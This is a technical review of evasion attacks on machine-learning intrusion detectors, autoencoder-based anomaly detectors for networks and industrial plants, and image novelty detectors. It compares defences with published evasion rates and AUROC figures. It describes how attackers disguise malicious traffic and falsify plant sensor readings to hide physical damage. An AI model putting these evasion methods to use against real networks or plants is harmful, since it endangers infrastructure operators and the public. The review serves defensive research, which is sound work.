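Retraining nearly doubled the detection of altered flows, but half of them still got through. The conditions favoured the detector, because Apruzzese and colleagues drew the training samples from the same altered datasets they used for testing, and the attacker did not adapt. Adding more than 10% of the altered flows to the training set might have helped.

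Distillation did slightly better even though it trained on no altered flows, so its benefit is less likely to depend on these particular additions. Training took 87 seconds on average, compared with 32 for the original forests. But the first forest trained on all the malicious flows, including those used for testing, so some information about the test flows may have reached the second forest.

No attack targeted the distilled forests specifically. Apruzzese and colleagues mention a 2017 attack that evaded distilled neural networks, but dismiss it because it assumes the attacker has complete control of the detector. Changing the duration alone barely affected the distilled forests, but changing several features at once lowered detection considerably. An attacker who knew only this could do better than the average in the table, even without any control of the detector.

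Removing features had the clearest drawback. The share of false alarms rose from 2.3% to 15.0%, and the forests also missed more unaltered attacks. The attacker can no longer influence the detector through those four features, but the list of removed features does not include the ones calculated from them, such as bytes per second. If those stayed in, changing the duration would still affect the result.

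### Training the attacker and the detector in turn

Adding fixed amounts is a crude form of attack. A 2026 design by Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues, in *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*, uses an attacker that learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries out changes and comes to favour those that earn a high reward. It can alter a malicious flow in up to ten steps, and after each step it receives the detector's exact estimate of the probability that the flow is malicious. The reward for a step is

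R = (1 − P) − 0.1‖δ‖ + D + B.

P is the detector's estimate and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. D is −1 if a separate anomaly detector flags the flow and usually 0.1 if not. B is 5 if P falls below 0.5, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise.

The defender then uses the successful evasions to improve the detector:

1. Train the attacker against the current detector.
2. Collect altered flows that evade the detector.
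3. Continue training the detector on the original data, the collected evasions and some extra normal flows.
4. Accept the new version only if its F1 score improves on held-out data and its false positive rate stays within a limit. Otherwise, keep the old version.

The F1 score combines precision and the detection rate, and is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches nothing.

Ioannou and colleagues tested four reinforcement-learning algorithms against two neural detectors and one based on decision trees. Before the attacks, all the detectors had F1 scores of at least 0.9995. On the altered flows, every score fell to zero, which means an evasion rate of practically 100%. A2C needed the fewest resources, taking an average of 17 minutes and 0.11 kilowatt-hours of energy. SAC needed the most, taking 4.4 hours and 1.68 kilowatt-hours with the same result.

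After hardening, the best detectors had an F1 score of 1.0000 on the ordinary test data, but they had scored just as well on it before. The score of zero comes from the flows that the attacker had altered. A detector without any retraining would therefore show the same apparent recovery. The final scores show that hardening did not harm ordinary detection, but they do not measure how well the detectors resist evasion.

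In one experiment, Ioannou and colleagues did train a fresh A2C attacker against a hardened detector, a neural network. They report F1 scores rather than evasion rates, but if there are almost no false alarms, as in their first tests, a detection rate of r gives

F1 = 2r/(1 + r).

An F1 score of 0.31 then means that the detector caught about 18% of the altered flows.

| Neural network | Attacker's training | F1 on newly altered flows | Approximate evasion rate | Time and energy for the round |
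|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 500 episodes | 0.00 | 100% | 22 minutes, 0.14 kWh |
| Hardened once | 1,200 episodes | 0.31 | 82% | 26 minutes, 0.17 kWh |
| Hardened twice | no fresh attacker reported | unknown | unknown | |

Hardening made the attacker's task longer, but about four in five altered flows still evaded detection. After the second round of retraining, the F1 score was 0.9998, again measured on the ordinary test data.

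Ioannou and colleagues limit each simulated change to 10% of a feature's range. As they define it, the limit applies to each step, so ten steps could move a feature across its entire range.

The separate anomaly detectors were trained only on normal flows, so they offer some evidence about one-class detection. The best of the four flagged 96.9% of the altered flows, averaged over the four attackers, with a false positive rate of 4%. But the attackers had only a weak incentive to avoid it, because getting past the main detector earned a reward of 5 and being flagged by the anomaly detector subtracted just 1.1. An attacker rewarded only for getting past both might do much better.

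### A layered detector trained on altered traffic

Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, also combine a two-class detector with one trained on normal traffic, but without repeated rounds of attack. The first layer consists of seven classifiers and a logistic regression that combines their predictions. An autoencoder then checks each flow this layer accepts and raises an alarm if it reconstructs the flow badly.

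Soltani and colleagues trained the first layer on traffic altered either by FGSM or by a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces altered flows and another tries to recognise them. Both attacks changed only features that earlier work had classified as changeable.

On the standard datasets NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, the layered detector caught 87.6% and 91.2% of the flows from the generative network, respectively. It caught 100% of the FGSM flows on NSL-KDD. These rates compare well with the others but seem to come with many false alarms. For the generative attack on UNSW-NB15, Soltani and colleagues also report a recall of 81.2%, which appears to be an average over malicious and normal flows. If so, the detector correctly classified less than 81.2% of the normal flows, and its false positive rate was above 18%. The autoencoder contributes to the false alarms because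 its threshold is set to flag about 5% of normal flows.

The comparison with other classifiers does not isolate the effect of retraining, because the others had trained only on unaltered traffic. Even without retraining, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier had a higher F1 score than the layered detector on UNSW-NB15 under both attacks, with 82.0% compared with 79.8% under the generative-network attack and 83.0% compared with 78.1% under FGSM. The attacks also targeted other models rather than the layered detector. To evade both layers, an attacker would need a flow that the classifiers accept and the autoencoder reconstructs well. This is probably harder than evading either layer alone, but the experiment did not test it.

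### How retraining can go wrong

In Novo's experiments, some retrained detectors became worse at detecting the original attacks, and others became more vulnerable to attacks they weren't trained on. Ioannou and colleagues describe another risk, which comes from using an anomaly detector to choose the training examples. Against the SAC attacker, an autoencoder and an isolation forest each flagged only about 60% of the altered flows. The average F1 score after hardening was 0.20 lower with either filter than without one. Ioannou and colleagues conclude that the filters left too many evasions out of the training data.

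That may be right, but the loss was the same to six decimal places for both filters, which would be odd if they had left out different flows. Ioannou and colleagues describe five kinds of main detector. If one of the five accepted every flow and the others were unaffected, the average F1 score would fall by 0.2. Average accuracy would fall by 0.92 percentage points, which matches the reported loss. But the acceptance rule requires the F1 score to improve, so it should have rejected such a detector.

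Even a rule that works as intended can accept a vulnerable detector, because it tests the new version on flows the defender set aside before the attack began rather than on flows from a newly trained attacker. After Ioannou and colleagues hardened a neural network once, it had an excellent score on ordinary data but still missed most newly altered flows. Training a new attacker before each decision would be a better safeguard, and it would be practical because training one with A2C takes 17 minutes on average.

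### Which changes a real host can make

Most of these experiments changed feature values without producing any packets. Ioannou and colleagues acknowledged this problem and repeated their test with an attacker who could change only 12 of the 39 features, mainly durations, gaps between packets, packet lengths and rates. They kept the other 27 fixed, including header lengths, flag counts and the TCP window size, reasoning that the network protocol or the operating system determines these values. They report that the attack still worked and that detection still recovered after hardening, but give no evasion rates.

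This division allows some impossible flows. For example, a flow with 10 packets in 5 seconds has a rate of 2 packets per second. The simulated attacker could double the duration to 10 seconds without changing the rate, which implies 20 packets, but the fixed flag counts would still be those of a 10-packet flow. The division also excludes changes that a real attacker could make. Someone with full control of a machine can change operating-system settings that affect the window size, and any extra packet adds a header. The restricted test could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker could achieve.

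Real attackers also differ in how much they are willing to change. Novo assumes that they leave the malware's main code alone, but describes a 2018 experiment in which Rigaki and Garcia rewrote malware to follow the durations and byte counts that a generative network suggested. But long delays reduce how often malware can contact its server. Apruzzese and colleagues add that flows longer than 120 seconds may exceed the recording software's limits, which could prevent an attacker from multiplying the duration by 100.

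Success rates vary widely among attacks designed for actual traffic. According to Ioannou and colleagues, Tan and colleagues evaded detectors in up to 35.7% of cases by changing only the timing of live traffic. Han and colleagues, whose method searches for altered traffic that a network could carry, succeeded in more than 97% of cases, and Soltani and colleagues report that Han and colleagues' own defence reduced this to 50%. Novo's attack succeeded about a quarter less often when it delayed real packets than when it made the same change only in the features. Having to send real packets can therefore make evasion harder, but defenders can't rely on this to stop an attacker who plans for it.

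## Autoencoder detectors for networks and industrial plants

Most of the flow detectors above were trained on labelled attacks, but an autoencoder is trained only on normal data. It learns how the parts of its input relate to one another, and an attacker who controls only some of those parts may struggle to preserve those relationships.

### What the reconstruction error measures

An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version. Designers expect this error to be high for unusual inputs, but it can be low.

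Suppose a machine normally sends and receives about the same number of packets per second, up to 10 each way. A simple autoencoder could compress the two counts to their average and rebuild both as that average. Normal traffic with 6 packets sent and 5 received becomes 5.5 and 5.5, a mean squared error of 0.25. An attack that sends 60 packets and receives 10 becomes 35 and 35, an error of 625. But if the attacker arranges for 60 packets to come back as well, the error is zero because the two counts are equal, even though the traffic is now further from normal.

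Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, found that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from any normal data. Its boundary around the normal data therefore need not be closed. Bouman and Heskes explain how linear autoencoders can fail in this way, and connect the problem to non-linear ones through experiments on tabular data and images.

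Averaging the squared error over many features also helps the attacker. With 43 features on a scale from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the autoencoder could get one feature wrong by 0.65 without raising an alarm if it rebuilt the other 42 perfectly.

### Kitsune and altered network traffic

Kitsune is a network detector that Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, designed to run on cheap devices, including a single core of a Raspberry Pi. For each packet, it calculates statistics about the size, number and timing of recent packets. *TAD* (2022), a paper on detecting evasion attacks, describes how Kitsune scores them:

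1. Put features that correlate with each other into the same group.
2. Give each group to its own small autoencoder and calculate the reconstruction error.
3. Feed these errors to a final autoencoder, and raise an alarm if its own reconstruction error exceeds a fixed threshold.

An early attack on Kitsune assumed full knowledge of the detector and directly changed the feature values the detector received. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) dates this attack to 2019. Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, instead altered recorded attack traffic packet by packet. Their attacker never sees the detector's output. The attacker can delay packets or insert new ones, but can't delete or reorder any. In the main experiments, the attacker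 could add at most one packet for every two original ones and make the traffic last at most five times as long as the original.

The attack first uses a generative network to propose feature values that are close to those of the original malicious traffic and that a surrogate detector accepts. It then tries different delays and extra packets to bring the traffic's real features as close as possible to the proposed values. The table shows how many of the malicious packets that Kitsune originally flagged got past it after these changes.

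| Attack traffic | Evasion rate, attacker knows Kitsune's features | Evasion rate, attacker does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending odd inputs to find flaws) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed flood | 55.9% | 33.1% |

The success rate of over 97% that Ioannou and colleagues cite applies to only three of the six kinds of traffic. The distributed flood was hardest to disguise because its original anomaly score was many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other kinds. The evasion attack reduced that score by more than 99.99%, but nearly half of the packets still scored above the threshold.

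Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on virtual machines to check that it still worked. The botnet found the same eight devices with the same 8,500 scans, but took 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8. The distributed flood's bandwidth fell by about a third, from 107 to 68 megabits per second. Evasion therefore weakens a flood, while a slower scan may be just as useful to the attacker.

Kitsune's design may make evasion easier. The 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread across more than half of Kitsune's feature groups. An isolation forest using the same features let through only 33.6% of the botnet traffic, although its F1 score on unaltered traffic was almost the same as Kitsune's (0.94 versus 0.95). Attacks designed for isolation forests might evade it more often.

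### Retraining Kitsune or removing features

Han and colleagues tried three defences on Kitsune. The table's middle column gives the starting evasion rates. For adversarial training, they labelled 80% of the generated feature values as malicious, retrained the detector with them and kept the rest for testing. They describe the effect on evasion as very limited and unstable. They do not explain how the autoencoder, which has no malicious class, used these examples, so an unsuitable training method may partly explain the poor result.

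They also suggest a more general reason. The generated feature values are only targets for the search, and the altered traffic rarely matches them exactly. Training on these values can make suitable targets harder to find, but it does not stop the attacker from changing the features that are easiest to manipulate.

The second defence used an ordinary feature-selection method to keep 80% of the features, which reduced evasion in some cases. The third kept the same number but chose them by simulating the attack. It scored each feature by how close the altered traffic came to the attacker's target, with a penalty if the traffic evaded detection, and then removed the 20% that were easiest to manipulate. Han and colleagues report that this reduced evasion by more than 50% in most cases. If they mean that evasion at least halved, the rate for a typical case like the botnet traffic would fall from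 99.4% to below 50%. Soltani and colleagues seem to have misread this result when they state that the defence reduced evasion *to* 50%.

None of the defences changed the F1 score by more than 5%. Apruzzese and colleagues saw a much larger loss when they removed four features from their random forests, perhaps because Kitsune's many statistics overlap more. But this overlap could also help an attacker who adapts, since delaying packets still changes the remaining timing features. Han and colleagues do not say whether they reran the search after removing the features. If they replayed the old traffic, they measured how much that traffic relied on the removed features, and a new search might recover some of the lost evasion.

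### Traffic as an image

*PANDA* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adapts attacks on image classifiers to network traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) explain in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that PANDA encodes the timing, addresses, ports and length of each packet as 235 bits. It stacks 235 packets into a square black-and-white image, which can be converted back into the packet fields. The attacker trains an autoencoder on images of normal traffic, calculates which changes to an attack image would help it pass, and applies them only to the 32 columns that encode the time between packets.

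Bunzel and Siwakoti propose two detectors for traffic altered in this way, intended to run alongside the main one. The first, the Residual Localisation Detector, calculates

S = reconstruction error in the timing columns / total reconstruction error

and raises an alarm if S is at least 0.16. For traffic from cameras, S averaged about 0.04 before the attack and 0.32 after it. The second, the Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency Detector, trains a small autoencoder on the timing bits alone and flags sequences that it rebuilds badly.

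| Detector | Altered sequences detected | Unaltered sequences wrongly flagged | Form of the altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Localisation | 99.7% | 2 of 39,058 | image in memory |
| Perturbation Consistency | 98.6% | 1 of 1,342 | saved as packets and read again |

The first detector did worse than its average on one smart light bulb, where it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans.

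Bunzel and Siwakoti tested both detectors only against an attacker assumed to be unaware of them, and they leave adaptive attacks for future work. They acknowledge that changing other fields while keeping the timing close to normal might evade both detectors, which look for changes in exactly the columns that PANDA alters.

It is also unclear how much of a threat the tested traffic posed. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered images as packets, most of the effect disappeared, and the main detector's scores returned almost to those of the undisguised attack. The second detector therefore mostly caught traffic that the main detector would probably have caught anyway. Bunzel and Siwakoti blame the loss on rounding and the need for timestamps to move forward. The step size of 0.5 may contribute, because it can turn a bit of 0 or 1 into 0.5, a value that no packet can carry. The printed attack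 formula also moves the bits in the direction that increases the reconstruction error, when an attacker needs to reduce it. This may be a notation error, but Bunzel and Siwakoti do not give an evasion rate that would settle the question.

Such problems lend some support to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023). In the 2026 revision, elShehaby and Matrawy still hold that these attacks are impractical, especially against dynamic detectors. Han and colleagues' replayed traffic is evidence against that position, at least for a detector that stays fixed.

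### Predicting the sensors of a plant

In a water or chemical plant, local controllers read the sensors, operate pumps and valves, and report to a central computer. Physical laws connect the readings. If a tank with a base of 20 square metres receives 10 cubic metres of water an hour and releases 6, its level rises 20 centimetres an hour. A false report of a steady level would contradict the readings from the two flow meters. An autoencoder can learn many such relationships from normal readings, without anyone writing down the equations.

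In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues tested how well an attacker can hide physical damage from this kind of detector. The attacker has already disturbed the plant, for example by switching a pump, and then changes the readings on their way to the central computer. The attacker must have the changes ready before the next reading is due and can alter readings only from the sensors they control.

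They compared three methods. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector repeatedly picks a sensor with a high reconstruction error and replaces its reading with the value from its normal range that lowers the overall error most. An attacker who doesn't know the detector trains a separate autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to turn the abnormal readings into plausible ones.

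The experiments used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and WADI, a physical test plant in Singapore with 82. The false positive rate was 1% for both. The table shows the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged. Except in the row for a single controller, Erba and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled an especially useful set of sensors.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Replay | Full knowledge of the detector | No knowledge of the detector |
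|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, no concealment: 60% | | | |
| All 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 25 | 94% | 16% | 37% |
| 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| 2 | 73% | 52% | 55% |
| WADI, no concealment: 68% | | | |
| All 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| 30 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
| 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |
| Those of one controller | 64% | 12% | 36% |

Replaying old readings works very well if the attacker controls every sensor, but if they control only some, replay can make detection *more* likely because the old readings contradict the true ones. An attacker who accounts for the relationships between sensors does much better. In WADI, changing four well-chosen sensors out of 82 reduced detection from 68% to 12%.

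Keeping the detector or its training data secret offers limited protection. On BATADAL, the attacker without knowledge of the detector needed about two milliseconds to alter each set of readings. The same method reduced detection by two other types of neural network, from 63% to 12% for one and from 67% to 18% for the other. Even when this attacker had only 5% of the normal data to train on, the original detector flagged just 22% of the attack.

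Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live at WADI. It caught four of five undisguised manipulations but none when they simulated an attacker who could alter every reading. They did not test a hardened detector. They think adversarial training does not apply because the defender has no examples of the plant under attack. A defender could still simulate attacks, as they did, but would need a training method that uses these examples. The alternative is a method that needs only normal data, like those used for some image detectors.

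### Thresholds chosen against the best attack

A detection rate does not measure how much damage an undetected attacker can do. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) measures how far an attacker can shift a critical reading without causing an alarm. A false reading is dangerous because a controller acts on it. If a reactor's reported temperature is below the true one, for instance, the controller heats the reactor further.

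Their detector is not an autoencoder, but it uses the same kind of relationships. It predicts each monitored sensor from the others and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds that sensor's own threshold. To push the critical reading as low as possible, an attacker who knows the whole system has to

minimise y′_c, subject to |y′ₛ − fₛ(y′₋ₛ)| ≤ τₛ for every monitored sensor s.

Here y′ₛ is the reported reading of sensor s, fₛ(y′₋ₛ) is the prediction from the other reported readings, τₛ is the threshold, and y′_c is the critical reading. The attacker can change at most B sensors.

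Suppose a detector predicts temperature as twice the pressure and raises an alarm if the reported temperature differs from the prediction by more than 3. The true temperature is 100 and the true pressure is 50. An attacker who controls only the temperature sensor can report 97 without raising an alarm. If the attacker also controls the pressure sensor, and another detector allows the pressure reading to be wrong by 1, the attacker can report a pressure of 49. The predicted temperature is then 98, so the attacker can report 95. Lowering the temperature threshold from 3 to 1 would reduce this shift from 5 to 3, but would also cause more false alarms.

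Ghafouri and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is NP-hard in general. For linear predictors, however, they can solve it as a mixed-integer linear program. They then treat the choice of thresholds as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds with the best available attack. The defender looks for thresholds that minimise the largest shift in any critical reading without raising the total number of false alarms beyond a set limit:

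1. Set the thresholds for an acceptable number of false alarms and calculate the attack that does the most damage.
2. Lower the threshold of the critical sensor that the attacker can shift most.
3. Raise the threshold of the sensor that the attacker can shift least, to keep the total number of false alarms about the same.
4. Calculate the best attack against the new thresholds, and repeat until the worst shift stops falling.

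Ghafouri and colleagues tested the method on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, with detectors for five critical sensors. The product stripper level was the most vulnerable reading and the reactor temperature the least, so the method tightened the first threshold and loosened the second. They report that the largest undetected shift fell significantly, with no increase in total false alarms.

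This evaluation is adaptive, since the attacker responds to every new set of thresholds. The program finds the best attack the model allows, so a weak search cannot inflate the result. But the thresholds come from a heuristic, so better ones may exist. The method protects the most exposed sensor by allowing larger shifts elsewhere, which makes sense only if the defender has correctly judged how dangerous each shift is.

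Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear regression, but they and an average of the two models often allowed the attacker a much larger shift. Ghafouri and colleagues could only search for a good attack on the neural networks, not calculate the best one, so the true difference may be even larger.

### Physical constraints compared with retraining

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, were more optimistic than Erba and colleagues. They found that an attacker could evade their plant detector only by giving up the intended physical effect, and suggest that physical laws make such detectors more trustworthy than other neural networks. The conclusions may differ because the attackers use false readings for different purposes. In Erba and colleagues' experiments, the readings only hide damage that the attacker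 causes in another way, so making them look normal does not reduce the damage. When the attacker causes damage through the readings themselves, as in the Tennessee-Eastman experiments, keeping them plausible limits what the attacker can do.

Constraints outside the attacker's control probably reduce evasion more than retraining does, although none of these experiments compares the two directly. Retraining Kitsune had little reliable effect. Cutting the budget of Han and colleagues' attacker to one extra packet for every five and at most twice the original duration lowered evasion by 20 to 30% in most cases, without any change to the detector. But a network defender usually can't impose that budget, and a patient attacker can accept a longer delay.

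Plant operators have more influence over which readings an attacker can change, but the benefit varies. With control of two sensors, the attacker who knew the detector could reduce detection from 60% to 52% in BATADAL, but from 68% to 25% in WADI. The defender therefore has to work out which sensors matter, not just how many are compromised. To do this, the defender could use Ghafouri and colleagues' optimisation to recalculate the largest undetected shift with different sensors out of the attacker's reach.

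Operators can protect sensor readings by authenticating the signals, so that the central computer rejects altered readings. Erba and colleagues expect full authentication to prevent attackers from concealing attacks at the plant level, but note that it would add overhead to normal operation. Many plants also use decades-old devices that don't support authentication. Even with authentication, an attacker who takes over the computer that runs the detector could change the readings after they arrive.

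## Image novelty detectors: adversarial training with normal data only

Erba and colleagues ruled out adversarial training for their plant detectors because a one-class detector has no examples of anomalies to train on. Researchers working on images have tried to get around this problem, and their benchmarks make the results fairly easy to compare.

Most of these benchmarks use a labelled image collection. Researchers train a detector on one class, count all the other classes as novel, repeat this for every class and average the results. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, and CIFAR-10 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. MVTec-AD, which is closer to a real application, contains photographs of 15 kinds of object and material, and its novel images show damaged examples.

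### Training on the worst small change

In image classification, adversarial training is a min-max problem. The defender looks for network parameters θ that

minimise the average of max ℓ(x′, y; θ) over all x′ that differ from x by at most ε in any pixel.

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most harmful small change to one image, and in the outer minimum, the defender tries to keep the penalty low even after that change. This method attacks the current network at every training step, unlike retraining in rounds.

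The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the single step of FGSM many times and cuts back any change larger than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows each to change by up to 8 levels. Such changes are hard to see but reduce detection far more than random noise of the same size. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, found that random noise lowered a standard measure of detection by 10–16%, while an optimised attack lowered it by 65–87%.

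If every training image is normal, the attack used during training can only make normal images look novel. The detector learns to keep accepting altered normal images, but it is not trained to reject novel images altered to look normal.

### Evasion and false alarms

Most of these papers measure success by the AUROC, the chance that a novel image scores higher than a normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the AUROC is 0 if every normal image scores higher than every novel one. The standard test attacks both kinds of image, lowering the scores of novel images and raising those of normal ones. Only lowering the scores of novel images is evasion, though an attacker might also want to raise the scores of normal images to cause false alarms.

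Suppose a detector scores a novel image 10 and a normal one 6, and a small change to either image can shift its score by 3. Attacking only the novel image lowers its score to 7, which is still higher than the normal image's. If the attacker also raises the normal image's score to 9, the order reverses. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, note that attacking both normal and novel images effectively doubles the attacker's budget.

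*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) tested the two directions separately. The table compares an ordinary autoencoder, one adversarially trained on normal images, and the paper's own method, PrincipaLS.

| Dataset and limit on change | Images attacked | No defence | Adversarial training | PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25/255 | none | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.973 |
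| | novel only (evasion) | 0.939 | 0.753 | 0.881 |
| | normal only | 0.167 | 0.745 | 0.905 |
| | both | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 | none | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.909 |
| | novel only (evasion) | 0.788 | 0.677 | 0.781 |
| | both | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | none | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.577 |
| | novel only (evasion) | 0.332 | 0.328 | 0.407 |
| | both | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.246 |

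Adversarial training helps a lot when both normal and anomalous images are under attack, and Lo and colleagues conclude that it applies to novelty detection. Against evasion alone, it made the detector worse. On MNIST, the detector did best with no defence, reaching an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.753 after adversarial training. Lo and colleagues explain that defences trained only on normal data overfit to altered normal images.

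AUROC also averages over all thresholds, most of which cause too many false alarms to be useful. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an intense attack lowered a hardened detector's AUROC by only 6.72%, but doubled the false positive rate at which it caught 95% of novel images. The AUROC figures here therefore don't show the evasion rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

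### Limiting what the autoencoder can represent

PrincipaLS exploits the fact that a one-class detector needs to describe only one kind of image. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the digit 8 may still rebuild a 3 reasonably well, which gives the 3 a low reconstruction error. PrincipaLS restricts the compressed version of the image so that the autoencoder can rebuild little except an 8:

1. The encoder turns the image into a small grid, with a list of numbers at each position.
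2. The detector replaces each list with a multiple of a single list that it learnt in training, so only one number per position remains.
3. It then approximates this grid of numbers with a combination of eight learnt patterns.
4. The decoder rebuilds an image from the result, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

The learnt list and patterns are fixed at test time, so an attacker can influence only how the detector combines them. On MNIST, when both kinds of image were attacked, step 2 raised the AUROC from 0.357 to 0.566, and step 3 raised it to 0.706. With a single pattern instead of eight, the AUROC was 0.549, because the detector lost too much information about normal digits.

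PrincipaLS also uses adversarial training on normal images, so the table does not show how the restriction alone would affect evasion. On MNIST, PrincipaLS recovers most of what adversarial training loses but still does slightly worse than no defence. On CIFAR-10, it does best of the three against evasion, but its score of 0.407 is below chance and the detector was poor to begin with.

Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for PrincipaLS, one of which tries to keep the restriction from changing the compressed image. Neither did more damage than the standard attack. That is reasonable evidence of robustness, though both attacks only add a term to the standard one. The restriction slows the detector by about 13%.

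APAE, an earlier defence by Goodge and colleagues, tries to remove the attacker's changes from each input at test time and does not alter training. It did badly when Lo and colleagues attacked both normal and anomalous images, with an AUROC of 0.104 on MNIST, and it ran 78% slower than an undefended autoencoder. Lo and colleagues criticise Goodge and colleagues for attacking only anomalous data, but that is the right test for evasion. The comparison that attacks normal and anomalous images separately does not include APAE, so the low AUROC is weak evidence about how well APAE resists evasion.

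### Re-tests with a stronger attack

Other defences added outside images to the training data as examples of novelty. Azizmalayeri and colleagues re-tested several of them in a related task, where all ten CIFAR-10 classes count as normal and the novel images come from eight other collections. They found three weaknesses in the earlier evaluations. Some had attacked only one kind of image, some had allowed changes of only 1/255, and some had attacked a classifier inside the system rather than the anomaly score.

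The last mistake made a defence called OSAD look much stronger than it was. Attacking the classifier left its AUROC at 0.813, while attacking the score directly lowered it to 0.544. The next table gives results for changes of up to 8/255. ALOE is a defence trained on altered outside images, and ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method.

| Detector | No attack | Evasion only | Both kinds attacked |
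|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained network, no defence | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OSAD | 0.698 | 0.407 | 0.154 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that almost all the earlier methods did worse than guessing when the attack targeted both normal and anomalous images. Against evasion alone, some of the defended detectors stayed slightly above 0.5, which is still too low to be useful.

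ATD trains a network to separate normal images from outliers, which are either real photographs of food or artificial examples that a second network generates to imitate normal data. During training, PGD alters the normal images and the food photographs. It does not need to alter the artificial examples because the second network already generates them to fool the detector. The test used 100 attack steps against ATD and only 10 against the other methods, so the comparison did not favour ATD in that respect.

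ATD did much worse in a later test where normal and novel images came from the same collection. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) split CIFAR-10's ten classes into normal and novel ones, and ATD's AUROC was only 0.490 even without an attack. One researcher, Mohammad Hossein Rohban, worked on ATD, RODEO and a third method, COBRA. All three papers re-test other groups' defences while proposing a replacement, so the re-tests aren't entirely disinterested. For PrincipaLS, at least, the RODEO re-test gave 0.236 on CIFAR-10, close to the original 0.246.

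### Manufacturing anomalies

RODEO and COBRA create anomalies from normal images, then use adversarial training to teach a detector to separate the anomalies from the normal images. This lets the detector train on altered anomalies as well as altered normal images. The difficulty is deciding what the anomalies should look like.

The RODEO paper argues that the artificial anomalies used in training should be diverse and close to normal data. In a simple version of its argument, normal data follow a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, real anomalies follow the same curve centered at 4, and the attacker can shift a value by 0.5. If the defender trains on artificial anomalies centered at 4, the best border between normal and anomalous values is 2, and about 7% of real anomalies evade detection under attack. If the artificial anomalies are centered at 7, the border moves to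 3.5 and half of the real anomalies evade detection.

In this example, a defender could fix the problem by setting the threshold from normal data instead, since the values rank the same in both cases. Distance alone therefore can't explain a lower AUROC. The argument for diversity is stronger, because if all the artificial anomalies lie on one side of the normal data, the detector may learn nothing about anomalies on the other side, and no threshold can correct that.

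RODEO creates its anomalies with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise:

1. Find words related to the normal class, such as "nail" for "screw", and add descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a normal image, but not enough to erase it.
3. Let the diffusion model remove the noise while a second model, which measures how well an image fits a text, steers the result towards one of the words.
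4. Discard images that still fit the normal label too well.

Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC without an attack and then under 1,000 steps of PGD on both normal and anomalous images. All the detectors used adversarial training and differed only in their source of anomalies.

| Anomalies used in training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MNIST, 8/255 | MVTec-AD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.644 / 0.152 | 0.601 / 0.116 | 0.419 / 0.000 |
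| Photographs from ImageNet | 0.873 / 0.693 | 0.900 / 0.428 | 0.646 / 0.000 |
| RODEO | 0.874 / 0.702 | 0.994 / 0.946 | 0.615 / 0.149 |

For CIFAR-10, photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, worked almost as well as RODEO's images. RODEO made a big difference for handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. RODEO did badly on MVTec-AD with or without an attack. Replacing one object with a related one may not teach the detector to notice a small local flaw, such as a scratch on a metal part.

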